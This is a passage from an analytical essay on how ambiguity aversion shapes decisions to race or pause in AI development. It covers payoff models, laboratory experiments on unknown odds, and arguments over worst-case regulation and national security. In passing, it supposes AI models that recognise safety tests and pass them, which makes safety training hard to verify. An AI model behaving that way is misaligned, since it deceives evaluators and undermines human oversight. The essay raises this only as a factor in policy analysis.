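Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving every firm more resources always speeds up AI, but that the effect on the risk of doom depends on the number of firms. According to UChicago Harris (2026), extra resources can make AI safer when there are few firms, because each can then do more safety work alongside its other research. The paper does not model ambiguity. A firm that judged AI by its worst estimate of the danger would presumably take fewer competitors than an ambiguity-neutral firm to conclude that success had a negative expected value. It might still race, as neutral firms do when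 they reach that conclusion.

### Spending on safety work

Uncertainty about the size of the danger affects safety spending differently from uncertainty about how well a safety program works. Suppose a player will race whatever happens and has the earlier payoffs, W = 1 and D = 9, so each percentage point of danger lowers her expected payoff by 0.1. She can spend 0.5 on a safety program that would halve the danger.

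Suppose a player's estimates of the danger are 1% and 15%. A neutral player uses the average, 8%, at which the program is worth 0.4 to her, so she does not buy it. A maxmin player uses 15%, at which the program is worth 0.75, so she buys it.

Now suppose the danger is known to be 15%, but nobody knows how much of it the program removes, only that the share is between 10% and 90%. A neutral player expects it to remove half and buys it. A maxmin player assumes it removes only 10%, which is worth 0.15, and doesn't buy it. Ambiguity aversion therefore favors safety measures with a dependable effect. Models that recognize tests make it hard to measure whether safety training has worked, so some ambiguity-averse developers may spend less on it than neutral ones would.

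Competition can also offset part of the benefit of safety work. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power that every laboratory devotes to safety from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%. Safer research makes speed less dangerous, so the laboratories raise the share they devote to capabilities from 50% to 75%.

Gan expects the same problem with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed. In the model, each laboratory still gains as much as before from going faster, so the accord does not slow the race.

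## Do people and policymakers behave this way?

Most of the players in the examples so far dislike ambiguity whatever is at stake, but real people are less consistent. Experiments usually find ambiguity aversion when people have a moderate chance of winning a prize, as in Ellsberg's two-color urn. This result may not apply to an AI catastrophe, which is a loss and which most forecasters think is unlikely.

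### Attitudes to unlikely losses

Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015), in *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*, used bets on stock indices and found a fourfold pattern. People avoided ambiguity about likely gains and unlikely losses, and sought it for unlikely gains and likely losses. People would behave this way if they shifted probabilities they distrust toward the middle. Small chances would then look larger, making an unlikely loss more frightening and an unlikely gain more tempting.

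In an AI race, the pattern would favor restraint as long as loss of control seemed unlikely. It would also give laggards more reason to try to win when their chances were slim.

The largest test covers 2,939 students in 30 countries. In *Off the charts*, L'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues (2018) had them value bets on a transparent urn of eight numbered balls and on an opaque one. For gains, the students on average gave up the equivalent of about 8 percentage points of winning chance to avoid the opaque urn. For losses the figure was only about 3 points, but the regression results imply that it was about 7 points when the chance of losing was 1 in 8 and almost zero when it was 7 in 8.

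Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015), in *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, got a less tidy answer from 501 people, each of whom saw only one kind of bet. One bag held chips in known proportions and the other in unknown proportions. The participants chose their own winning or losing color in advance, so the experimenters could not rig the unknown bag against them. About two thirds or more of the people facing each bet then gave answers consistent with neutrality in a second, more detailed task. The table shows how many chose the unknown bag, with and without these people:

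| Bet | Everyone | Without the near-neutral |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of winning €20 | 39% | 15% |
| 10% chance of winning €20 | 58% | 71% |
| 50% chance of losing €20 | 48% | 65% |
| 10% chance of losing €20 | 63% | 28% |

The right-hand column shows the fourfold pattern, but each figure comes from only 17 to 26 people. In the full sample, a majority preferred the unknown bag when the chance of loss was 10%, which is the case most like an AI catastrophe.

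This difference could affect whether someone races. The firm in the earlier example is indifferent between racing and pausing when p is 10%. In the second task, the median person treated an unknown 10% chance of loss like a known 9% chance, and at 9% the firm would race. Among people who were clearly not neutral, the median was 15%, and at that level the firm would pause.

Kocher and colleagues also tested a bet that, like racing, offered a probable gain and a small chance of loss. It paid €10 with a 90% chance and cost €10 otherwise. Of 69 people, 58% chose the unknown bag, which is not significantly different from half. In the second task, however, the group was significantly ambiguity-averse. The two methods should have given the same result, so this bet gives little guidance on how people would treat a gamble like the AI race.

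Some forecasters put the risk of losing control of AI well below 10%. *Zooming in on Ambiguity Attitudes* (Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu, 2018) studied rare events with 99 students, who could win or lose €300 depending on which ticket was drawn from a bag. Each ticket had a number from 1 to 200, but the students did not know how many tickets there were or which numbers appeared. A third of the students behaved almost neutrally. The rest overweighted the rare events, more strongly for losses than for gains.

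The students also gave several rare events more total weight when judging them separately than when judging them together. By the same logic, an official who considers sabotage, escape and accidental misuse one at a time could be more alarmed than one who considers "loss of control" as a whole, even if both have the same evidence.

Overweighting may not last, however. Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu cite research in which people partly neglected rare events they had learned about from experience rather than from a description. So far, people know loss of control only from descriptions. Each powerful model released without disaster adds to people's experience and may make them less cautious than the evidence warrants.

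What people count as a loss also matters. For losses of moderate to high probability, only a minority of studies find ambiguity aversion, according to *Ambiguity attitudes, framing, and consistency*. Leaders who believe they will fall behind unless they race may see a pause as a nearly certain loss. An ambiguous gamble that might avoid that loss could then appeal to them because its odds are unclear.

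### How much people differ

Attitudes to ambiguity also vary widely around the average. *The Distribution and Relevance of Ambiguity Attitudes* (von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann, 2025) followed 2,177 Dutch adults through six surveys between 2018 and 2021. They chose between a lottery with known odds and a €20 prize that depended on the stock market. About 30% were close to ambiguity-neutral, 27% were ambiguity-averse, 23% were ambiguity-seeking, and 20% answered too erratically to reveal much about their attitude.

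These attitudes seem to be lasting traits. After correcting for measurement error, von Gaudecker and colleagues found no systematic change in people's ambiguity aversion over time. People who disliked ambiguity about the stock market disliked it to the same degree when asked about winter temperatures. How strongly they reacted to changes in the odds was less consistent between the two topics, perhaps because people find some topics more ambiguous than others. This fits the smooth model, which separates how much ambiguity a player perceives from how much she dislikes it.

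Other characteristics are poor predictors of ambiguity aversion. In the 30-country study, l'Haridon and colleagues could explain only about 3% of the variation between individuals. A government that knew a foreign leader's age, sex and education would still have almost no idea how that leader would react to unknown odds.

### Doubt about an opponent

People who are averse to betting on an urn with unknown contents are not necessarily averse to facing an unknown opponent. Some players may find another person easier to predict than a draw from an urn, because they can imagine that person's reasoning. Others may find the person harder to predict, or may dislike depending on someone else.

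Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper (2006), in *Granny versus Game Theorist*, tried to vary this doubt directly. They had 18 participants, mostly students at Bonn, play the same games against the previously recorded choices of a professor of game theory and of an 84-year-old grandmother from a village in Saxony who had found the experiment hard to understand. On a scale from 0 to 5, participants rated their certainty about the professor's behavior at 3.3 and about the grandmother's at 1.6.

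Each game had a cautious action that a sufficiently ambiguity-averse player would choose. In one, for example, it paid 25 whatever the opponent did, while the bolder equilibrium action paid either 100 or nothing. The participants were more cautious against the grandmother in every type of game:

| Type of game | Cautious choices against the professor | Against the grandmother |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic complements | 21% | 36% |
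| Strategic substitutes | 18% | 28% |
| Several equilibria | 33% | 55% |

With so few participants, the differences are only weakly significant. In two further groups of 18, one played only against the grandmother and the other played among themselves, with no significant difference between the groups. The experimenters were surprised that participants who faced only the grandmother were more cautious against her than those who also faced the professor. The evidence is more convincing that participants in most versions chose the cautious action more often as its guaranteed payoff rose, as the theory predicts.

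A larger test with 181 students in Delhi and Exeter also used games of complements and substitutes. About 69% of the players in one role chose the sure payoff in the games with complements, as did 54% and 65% in the two games with substitutes. Nash equilibrium predicted these choices poorly. The students were much less cautious when betting on draws from urns. When every bet paid 100, 73% chose the bet with known odds, but when the known-odds bet paid only 95, 74% chose a bet with unknown odds. Exeter students who faced both local and Indian opponents were not consistently more cautious against the Indian ones.

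These results support part of the earlier rule about how pessimism changes speed. In the games with the grandmother, the opponent's action either helped the player and was a complement to the player's own action, or hurt the player and was a substitute for it. Under the rule, pessimists should do less in both cases. The games did not test the prediction that matters most for an arms race, which is that a pessimist speeds up when a rival's speed harms her and makes her own speed more valuable.

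Choosing a sure payoff may also reflect ordinary risk aversion. In an AI race, a state that pauses has no guaranteed payoff, because its rival may still race. People who prefer safe options in the laboratory therefore might not see a pause as safe.

Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes*, separated these motives more carefully. They asked 228 people how much money they would accept instead of a bet whose payoff depended on known odds, unknown odds or another person's choice. They compared each answer with the same person's forecast to estimate whether that person disliked the source of the uncertainty or expected a bad outcome.

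The median participant had no general dislike of unknown odds or unknown opponents. But in a stag hunt, the median participant gave the better outcome 6.5 percentage points less weight than their own forecast implied. In an entry game, where each player does better if the other makes the opposite choice, the median participant gave the better outcome 21 points more weight than their forecast implied. These figures exclude about 100 people who gave inconsistent answers, but the effects go in the same directions in the full sample.

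Both tendencies could work against restraint in an AI race. In a stag hunt, pessimism about the rival can end a pause. In a game of chicken, distrust could make both states pause, but optimism could undo this. In the earlier chicken example, a state races if it puts less than 25% weight on its rival racing. If it forecasts a 40% chance that the rival will race, then shifts 21 points toward the outcome it hopes for, that weight falls to 19% and it races. The entry game had different payoffs from chicken, so this example shows only how much such a shift could matter.

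Other experiments have found mixed results. Bruttel and colleagues describe work by Greiner in which people gave up a lot to avoid depending on a partner, even though they thought the partner would probably treat them well. In a different game, Ivanov found that 32% of players liked uncertainty about their opponent and 22% disliked it. Attitudes toward uncertainty about other players seem to depend on the game, whereas the standard models treat them as fixed traits of the player.

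### A disaster with an unknown threshold

The experiments closest to a shared AI catastrophe come from research on climate change. In these experiments, a group can prevent a disaster only if its members together contribute enough money. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg compared groups that knew the amount needed with groups that knew only a range. Most groups that knew the amount reached it, but cooperation collapsed in groups that knew only the range. Uncertainty about how much damage the disaster would do had little effect.

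To see why the unknown threshold matters so much, suppose a disaster would cost each of ten players 30, and each unit of prevention costs 1.

- **Known threshold:** If the group needs 150 units and the other nine players have given 135, the last player gladly gives 15 to avoid losing 30.
- **Threshold with known odds:** If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, each unit in that range lowers the danger by one percentage point. That is worth 3 to the group but only 0.30 to the player who pays for it, so nobody contributes.
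- **Ambiguous threshold, maxmin players:** Each player acts as if the group needs all 200 units. If the others have given 180, she gives 20 to avoid losing 30. If they have given only 135, she would need to give 65, so she gives nothing.

The problem is a prisoner's dilemma when the odds are known, but ambiguity aversion can turn it into a stag hunt, where full prevention is an equilibrium only if each player trusts the others to contribute a great deal. In this example, ambiguity could lead to a better outcome than known odds.

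In a laboratory experiment, ambiguity reduced cooperation more than risk did. *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2015) compared a known threshold, one with known odds and one with unknown odds. Groups always succeeded when they knew the threshold. They were generally less successful when it was uncertain, especially when they did not know the odds. Groups coped better if members made early and credible commitments, which fits the idea that doubt about the technology is most harmful when it adds to doubt about other people.

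Developers may face a similar threshold if AI becomes uncontrollable beyond some level of capability that nobody can identify in advance. However, the climate games differ from the basic race-or-pause game because every contribution can help, which makes them more like a contest in which each laboratory adds its own danger. They also show how groups behave when the threshold is ambiguous, but not whether ambiguity aversion is the reason.

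### An experimental AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han had 338 online participants play rival companies in pairs. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player in front at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

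A winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a stated maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

In their preregistered hypotheses, Fernández Domingos and Han expected people to be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and expected risk preferences, measured in a separate task, to predict Unsafe choices. They found no significant difference between the two maximums, and risk preferences did not predict Unsafe choices.

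A later, exploratory analysis suggested that players' choices were related to how the race was going. Among players who had just chosen Safe and were level with their rival, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe as if the rival had chosen Safe. After both players had chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step a player was ahead, although this result was not significant in every version of the analysis. People who started with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

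The rules may partly explain the null result for the maximum risk, because even a high maximum did little to remove the temptation to edge ahead. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays Safe. A player who does the same shares the prize and earns 59. A player who chooses Unsafe just once wins the whole prize unless there is a setback, and the chance of one is only 10% even when the maximum is 90%, so the expected payoff is about 99.

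A rival who retaliates weakens that temptation. Fernández Domingos and Han built a model with four simple strategies. When the maximum is 90%, the only equilibrium is to start with Safe and then copy the rival. At 10% and 60%, the equilibrium strategies start with Unsafe. The participants did not clearly make this switch, which suggests they paid more attention to their rival than to the stated danger.

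The experiment provides little evidence about ambiguity aversion. Players knew the odds of a setback, and Fernández Domingos and Han report no measure of attitudes to ambiguity. Players were uncertain about their rivals, but the experiment did not vary that uncertainty. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it. With a shared catastrophe, careful players would have had even weaker selfish reasons to hold back, since a rival's carelessness could ruin them too. The experiment would be much closer to the race-or-pause game if it hid the maximum risk from some pairs and made a setback hurt both players.

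### From individuals to governments

Nearly all of this evidence comes from students and members of the public. An important exception is *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?* (2020), in which Loïc Berger and Valentina Bosetti tested policymakers at the 2015 United Nations climate conference in Paris. The policymakers were generally ambiguity-averse, and this did not seem to result simply from trouble calculating odds. Those with more quantitative training handled multi-stage gambles differently but disliked unknown probabilities about as much as the others.

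This suggests that expertise does not remove ambiguity aversion. But the policymakers were betting on urns for money, the kind of choice in which aversion is most common. The experiment did not measure how they would react to a small chance of disaster or to a rival who might exploit their caution.

The Dutch survey gives some reason to expect less ambiguity aversion among leaders. Von Gaudecker and colleagues found that the near-neutral group was the most educated and numerate and the least averse to risk. Executives who have chosen to build frontier AI may resemble that group. The survey also links ambiguity aversion to real behavior. Ambiguity-averse people put less of their money into risky assets, even after allowing for wealth and risk aversion. But L'Haridon and colleagues cite a large field experiment in India in which measured ambiguity aversion did not predict who bought insurance.

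Governments also decide in groups. Keller and colleagues found that pairs of people deciding together were still ambiguity-averse. Keck and colleagues found that groups were more likely than individuals to make ambiguity-neutral choices, and that people moved toward neutrality after discussing a choice with others. A cabinet might therefore be less averse to unknown odds than its members would be alone. But officials answer to voters and superiors, and l'Haridon and colleagues note that expecting scrutiny may increase ambiguity aversion. The net effect could depend on whether a government debates its AI policy in public or decides it in secret.

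This variety makes a joint pause harder to sustain if the pause depends on both sides disliking ambiguity. In the earlier example, an ambiguity-averse state would pause only if it thought there was at least a 63% chance that its rival was averse too. Only 27% of the Dutch sample belonged to the averse group. Leaders are not random members of the public, and more of them might be cautious about an unlikely catastrophe than about a bet on the stock market. Still, a state would need specific evidence about its rival before it could reasonably put the chance at 63% or higher.

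## Should a government plan for the worst case?

Ambiguity aversion is common, but economists disagree about whether it is a mistake. How people treat unknown odds therefore does not show how a government should treat them.

### The case for caution

In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) imagine a health official who must decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard package for newborns. The vaccine prevents deaths from one virus but can itself kill, and nobody knows the probabilities. Some babies will probably die whatever she decides, and she will have to face their parents. Gilboa and colleagues think it would be irrational for her to pick a probability arbitrarily and act on it.

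Savage's rules require only that a person's choices be consistent with one another. Someone who gives zero probability to smoking being harmful can obey all of them, and no evidence will ever change his mind, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that rational beliefs also need grounds. When the evidence supports no particular probability, the official can either invent a number or admit ignorance and break one of Savage's rules. They consider neither option perfectly rational, but think admitting ignorance is sometimes the more rational of the two.

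She could then follow a default, as doctors follow common practice unless they have a good reason to depart from it, or she could use maxmin, a form of worst-case analysis. Gilboa and colleagues apply both methods to an American administration considering war against a country that may be building nuclear weapons. Peace is the default, and they present the worst-case analysis as an argument for caution.

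But which choice is cautious depends on the outcome the administration fears most. Maxmin leads it to hold back if it fears a needless war, but could lead it to attack if it fears a nuclear-armed enemy more. The default is no clearer in an AI race, where one official may consider it normal to continue development and another to wait for proof of safety.

### Plans that come undone

Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009) that ambiguity aversion is an error. Much of their case concerns decisions made in stages. They illustrate these decisions with urns in a draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008).

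Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A player wins $100 if a ball drawn from it is yellow. If it is not, she learns this and can then bet on red or black for the same prize.

1. Before the draw, she compares two plans. Betting on black means she wins with black or yellow, a chance of exactly 2/3. Betting on red means she wins with red or yellow, a chance anywhere from 1/3 to 1. A maxmin player plans to bet on black.
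2. She learns that the ball is not yellow. If she updates each prior by Bayes' rule, the chance of red is now between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black is between 0 and 2/3.
3. Red now has the better worst case, so she switches to red.

The switch can leave her worse off whichever ball is drawn. Suppose she could have had the bet on red or yellow for free, but paid $1 for the two-stage version because she planned to choose black. After switching, she holds the bet she turned down and is $1 poorer.

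A player who foresees the switch would rather not hear whether the ball is yellow. If she treats dollars as utilities, she values the plan to bet on black at $67 and the plan to bet on red at $33, so she would pay up to $33 not to find out. Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider this absurd, especially since she is supposed to be troubled by a lack of good information.

A government could have the same problem with safety tests. Suppose it has no rival and knows that p is 8%, so racing is worth +0.20. It can run a free test that comes back clean half the time, but nobody knows what the result means. Perhaps every dangerous model fails, or perhaps every one recognizes the test and passes. After either result, p could be anywhere from 0 to 16%. Racing is worth −0.60 at 16%, so a maxmin government pauses whatever the test shows. At 8% it prefers to race, so it would decline the test.

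Ambiguous information can also end a pause. In the race-or-pause game, a maxmin state that judges the danger at 15% keeps pausing as long as its rival is less than 37% likely to race. Suppose the state knows this chance is 30% and then receives an intelligence report. Such reports are alarming half the time, but the source may be honest or may be planting the opposite of the truth. Whatever the report contains, the chance that the rival races now ranges from 0 to 60%, and the state acts on the worst case and starts to race.

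A player can avoid these reversals by adjusting her beliefs to fit her plan. Hanany and Klibanoff proposed a rule under which she discards the priors that would make her switch. In the urn example, she would drop every prior that gave black less than a one-in-six chance. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that nothing she has learned counts against those priors.

They also show that sticking to a plan can make her choice depend on money she has already spent. Suppose she must now pay extra before the draw to be able to win on yellow. If the extra costs $30, she buys it and later bets on black, but if it costs $40, she declines and later bets on red. Yet by the time she bets, she knows the ball is not yellow, so the extra no longer matters.

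Under maxmin, one extreme forecast can already determine the choice. If officials may also discard forecasts to protect a plan, they could justify almost any policy by choosing which forecasts to count.

### How defenders reply

Siniscalchi argues in *Two out of three ain't bad* that these problems come from a trade-off. If a theory of staged decisions allows every attitude to ambiguity, it can't both judge each choice only by what can still happen and have people carry out their plans. Expected utility can do both because it rules out ambiguity aversion.

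Siniscalchi drops the requirement that people always want to carry out their plans. A player who expects to switch to red treats the switch as a constraint on her plan, and she can avoid the information to stop herself from switching. If she could commit to black, the information would never hurt her, because she could ignore it. Siniscalchi accepts that a player who fails to foresee the switch and wastes $1 is irrational.

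Smokers who throw out their cigarettes restrict their own later choices in a similar way. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reject the comparison because a craving is a physical fact, whereas people can change how they reason about uncertainty. Siniscalchi replies that a player who has reconsidered her preferences and kept them has no reason to be embarrassed, even if her critics would be embarrassed to hold them.

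Governments can sometimes commit themselves in ways that the player cannot. A law could specify in advance what follows from each test result, and a treaty could specify what evidence releases a party from a pause. A government bound by such rules would have less reason to avoid ambiguous information, but a later government could remove this protection by repealing the law or leaving the treaty.

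Gilboa and colleagues raise a different difficulty for Savage's rules. To apply them to a decision about war, a president must form beliefs about what would happen under every option, although nobody will observe the results of the options not chosen. Similarly, a state that races will never find out what would have happened if it had paused. Gilboa and colleagues think it may be less irrational to break a rule in such a case than to make up probabilities and take them seriously.

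Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that Ellsberg's results may reflect a habit from ordinary life. People who offer a bet often know more than the person they approach, as a used-car seller does, or can influence the odds, so it makes sense to be cautious. People may then apply the same caution to urns that nobody has rigged. If this is right, a state has more reason to be wary of a rival, who can act on private knowledge, than of a technology whose dangers nobody knows. A regulator would also have good reason to be wary of a better-informed developer.

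Both sides agree that Bayesian methods do not explain what makes a belief reasonable. In *Rejoinder* (2009), their reply to critics, Al-Najjar and Weinstein credit Gilboa, Schmeidler and others with exposing this weakness. In AI policy, a government that settles on p = 8% may therefore act consistently on a number it has no good reason to believe, but one that uses a range may have to bind itself in advance to avoid undoing its own plans.

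### Two worst cases that point in opposite directions

A government that accepts the case for caution still has to decide which disaster to guard against. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, uses Pascal's wager to illustrate a similar problem. The wager is the argument that someone unsure whether God exists should live as a believer because there is so much to gain. In Nehring's version, more than 20 rival faiths each promise paradise only to their own followers, and no evidence favors any of them.

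With Nehring's payoffs, following a particular faith makes sense only for someone who gives its god at least a 5% chance. The same reasoning would support every other faith equally well, but if more than 20 gods each had a 5% chance, the total would exceed 100%. Nehring concludes that the believer has no sound reason to choose any of the faiths. The example concerns hopes, but the same problem can arise with fears.

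In an AI race, fear of losing control argues for pausing, and fear of falling under a rival's safe AI argues for racing. The table uses the base game with W = L = 1, D = 9 and estimates of p that average 8% and go no higher than 15%:

| Danger the state assumes | What it assumes the rival will do | Value of racing | Value of pausing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Pause | +0.20 | 0 | Race |
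| 15% | Pause | −0.50 | 0 | Pause |
| 8% | Race | −0.72 | −1.64 | Race |
| 15% | Race | −1.35 | −2.20 | Race |

The state pauses only if it assumes the worst about the technology and the best about its rival. Once it assumes the worst about both, the expected harm from loss of control cancels out, as before, and racing comes out ahead by

(1 − p)(W + L)/2.

With W = L = 1, the gap is 0.85 when p is 15% and still 0.60 when p is 40%. A larger L widens the gap. L may be at least as hard to estimate as p, because no state has yet been dominated by a rival with advanced AI, and the harm could range from lost markets to lost independence.

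Suppose a state's estimates of L run from 1 to 9. Racing and pausing both have their worst payoffs at 9, so a maxmin state uses that figure. At a p of 15%, racing's advantage over pausing then grows to 4.25, compared with 2.55 for a neutral state that uses the midpoint of 5. Ambiguity about L therefore strengthens the case for racing against a rival who will race anyway.

A government might even consider defeat worse than loss of control, which would make L larger than D. If it paused, the worst case would then be that the rival's AI turns out to be safe.

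### What would change the result

The state would pause even against a rival that is certain to race if a second racer added enough danger, as in the game of chicken. The threshold depends on L. When the danger with one racer is 15%, the danger with two has to exceed 24% if L is 1, and 36% if L is 3. If L is 9, which is as bad as loss of control, the state would pause only if a joint race made catastrophe certain. A state that also assumes the worst about L may therefore race even if it believes that two racers are far more dangerous than one.

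Verification can also change the result. Suppose each state has some chance of detecting a rival's secret race early enough to join it on equal terms. If detection is certain, no state can race alone. The choice is then between a joint pause, worth 0, and a joint race, worth −1.35 when p is 15%. A state loses nothing by pausing, because it can still join if its rival races.

Imperfect detection also helps a state that has some trust in its rival:

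| Chance of detecting a secret race in time | Largest weight on a racing rival at which a maxmin state still pauses |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.94 |

A government that plans for the worst case treats its rival as certain to race. It will race too, even if inspections catch cheating 90% of the time, because pausing leaves it a 10% chance of falling behind. Only perfect inspections could persuade it to pause, although imperfect ones could persuade a government that is merely suspicious.

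### Worst cases for a regulator

Most proposals for regulating AI under uncertainty concern a government and its own developers. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues directly for maximin, another name for maxmin. Tokson was responding to an argument in AI Snake Oil that governments should not restrict people on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The worst case Tokson considers is human extinction. Tokson argues that if regulation meaningfully reduces that risk, governments should not wait until the risk can be measured precisely.

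Tokson also argues that experts can roughly estimate the risk by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that lead to it, such as developing an extremely capable AI and failing to align it with human goals. This weakens the case for maximin, because the more a government trusts such estimates, the less reason it has to ignore how likely each outcome is. The argument leaves out how a foreign rival would respond if the government regulated.

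In *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) thinks that Knightian uncertainty is real and may apply to AI. He finds it tempting to eliminate the worst case, but sees serious problems if doing so would impose high risks and costs, remove large benefits or possible "miracles", or create uncertain risks of its own.

Pausing alone in an AI race could be expensive, delay medical advances, and expose the country to a rival's victory, whose probability and harm are both unknown. Sunstein's conditions do not refer to a rival, but they give a regulator a reason to consider one. They therefore support maximin much better for cheap safety measures than for a unilateral pause.

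In *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis*, a paper for the Institute for Law & AI, Farber (2022) looks for a method that American agencies could use for unprecedented or very rare catastrophes, including runaway AI, climate tipping points and pandemics. Under the White House budget office's guidance, then almost 20 years old, agencies were to describe several scenarios when they could not estimate probabilities, but the guidance included little on how to construct or compare the scenarios.

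Farber considers maxmin too blunt when precautions are expensive and prefers alpha-maxmin, the weighted average of the best and worst cases. An official would have to answer only three questions:

- What is the best case plausible enough to consider?
- What is the worst?
- How optimistic or pessimistic should the government be in weighing them?

The arithmetic is simple, and legislators and journalists can see an official's value judgment. The smooth model, by contrast, requires a numerical weight for each probability distribution, which Farber doubts anyone can supply when the uncertainty is deep.

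Accounting for a rival's response, which Farber does not do, can make the degree of pessimism irrelevant. In the earlier example with no rival and estimates of 1% and 15%, an official raced if α, the weight on the worst case, was below about 0.64. Now suppose a rival may race or pause. Racing is worth +0.90 at best and −1.35 at worst, while pausing is worth 0 at best and −2.20 at worst. Racing is better in both cases, so the official races at any α. With perfect detection, racing is worth −0.09 at best and −1.35 at worst, while pausing is worth 0 at best and −1.35 at worst, so pausing is at least as good at any α.

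Farber also discusses Robust Decision Making, a RAND method that tests policies in hundreds to hundreds of thousands of simulated futures. Analysts find the conditions in which a policy fails, redesign the policy and repeat. They could include different rival strategies among the futures, but would also need to let the rival react to each redesign.

Koh and Sanguanmoo work out a policy for a regulator who does not know what a developer will learn about a technology's dangers. Their worst case is the pattern of learning that leaves the regulator worst off. They find that the best guarantee comes from a simple policy in which the developer pays a fixed fee to take part and no additional tax as research advances, but must stop at a hard limit.

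The policy relies on the developer wanting to continue at least as long as the regulator would with the same beliefs. If bad news leads the developer to stop below the limit, the regulator would therefore want to stop too. The limit protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, where the developer becomes hopeful enough to continue but not enough to satisfy the regulator.

Suppose a technology has an even chance of being harmful, and a harmful one has a 20% chance of causing a visible accident at each stage of research. After five stages without an accident, the probability that it is harmful falls from 50% to about 25%. A developer might continue at 25% when a regulator who counts the harm to everyone else would stop. A tax that rises steadily with research may not prevent this, because if the developer learns about the risk in the worst possible pattern, it stays just optimistic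 enough to keep paying the tax and continue.

If the regulator is also learning, the limit should change under the best policy as the regulator's own view of the danger changes. That gives governments a reason to build their own expertise instead of relying on what developers tell them.

This model has one regulator and one developer. In a race, a rival abroad could exceed the limit, and a loss of control there would harm both countries. A national limit therefore guarantees little protection against a shared catastrophe unless the rival accepts a limit too.

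### Worst cases for national security

Writers on national security often worry about a different disaster. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) fear that a geopolitical crisis driven by AI will catch the United States unprepared. They compare AI with the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In each case, they argue, policymakers could foresee many of the underlying forces but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms those forces might take.

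Chorev and Predd want U.S. leaders to prepare for several possible futures, reduce risks and "turbocharge U.S. competitiveness". They do not conclude that the United States must either race or pause. They treat competition with China as part of the setting, so China's reaction could determine whether their advice works. Emergency plans and stronger defenses would be useful however China responded, but faster American development might lead China to speed up too.

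Another RAND proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), focuses on rivalry between states, which could end in strategic disaster if they race all-out to AGI. States might enter such a race because they expect the first to reach AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Drawing on what stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry, the paper recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop defenses against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is meant to deter aggression without trying to win or slow the race.

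In the base game, such defenses would reduce L, the harm to the United States from losing. If L fell from 1 to 0.2, a maxmin United States that judged the danger at 15% could put a weight as high as 0.50 on its rival racing and still pause, up from 0.37.

The same defenses might reduce what the rival could gain by winning. If the rival's W fell from 1 to 0.5, the level of estimated danger above which it would prefer to keep a joint pause would fall from 10% to about 5%. Even an ambiguity-neutral rival that estimated the danger at 8% would then keep the pause if it expected the United States to do the same.

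Frelinger and Mueller's strategy could therefore make restraint easier, although that is not its aim. It would work less well if the rival mistook the new defenses for preparations to race. And if the United States were certain that its rival would race, it would still race too, although with L at 0.2 it would gain only 0.51 by doing so instead of 0.85.
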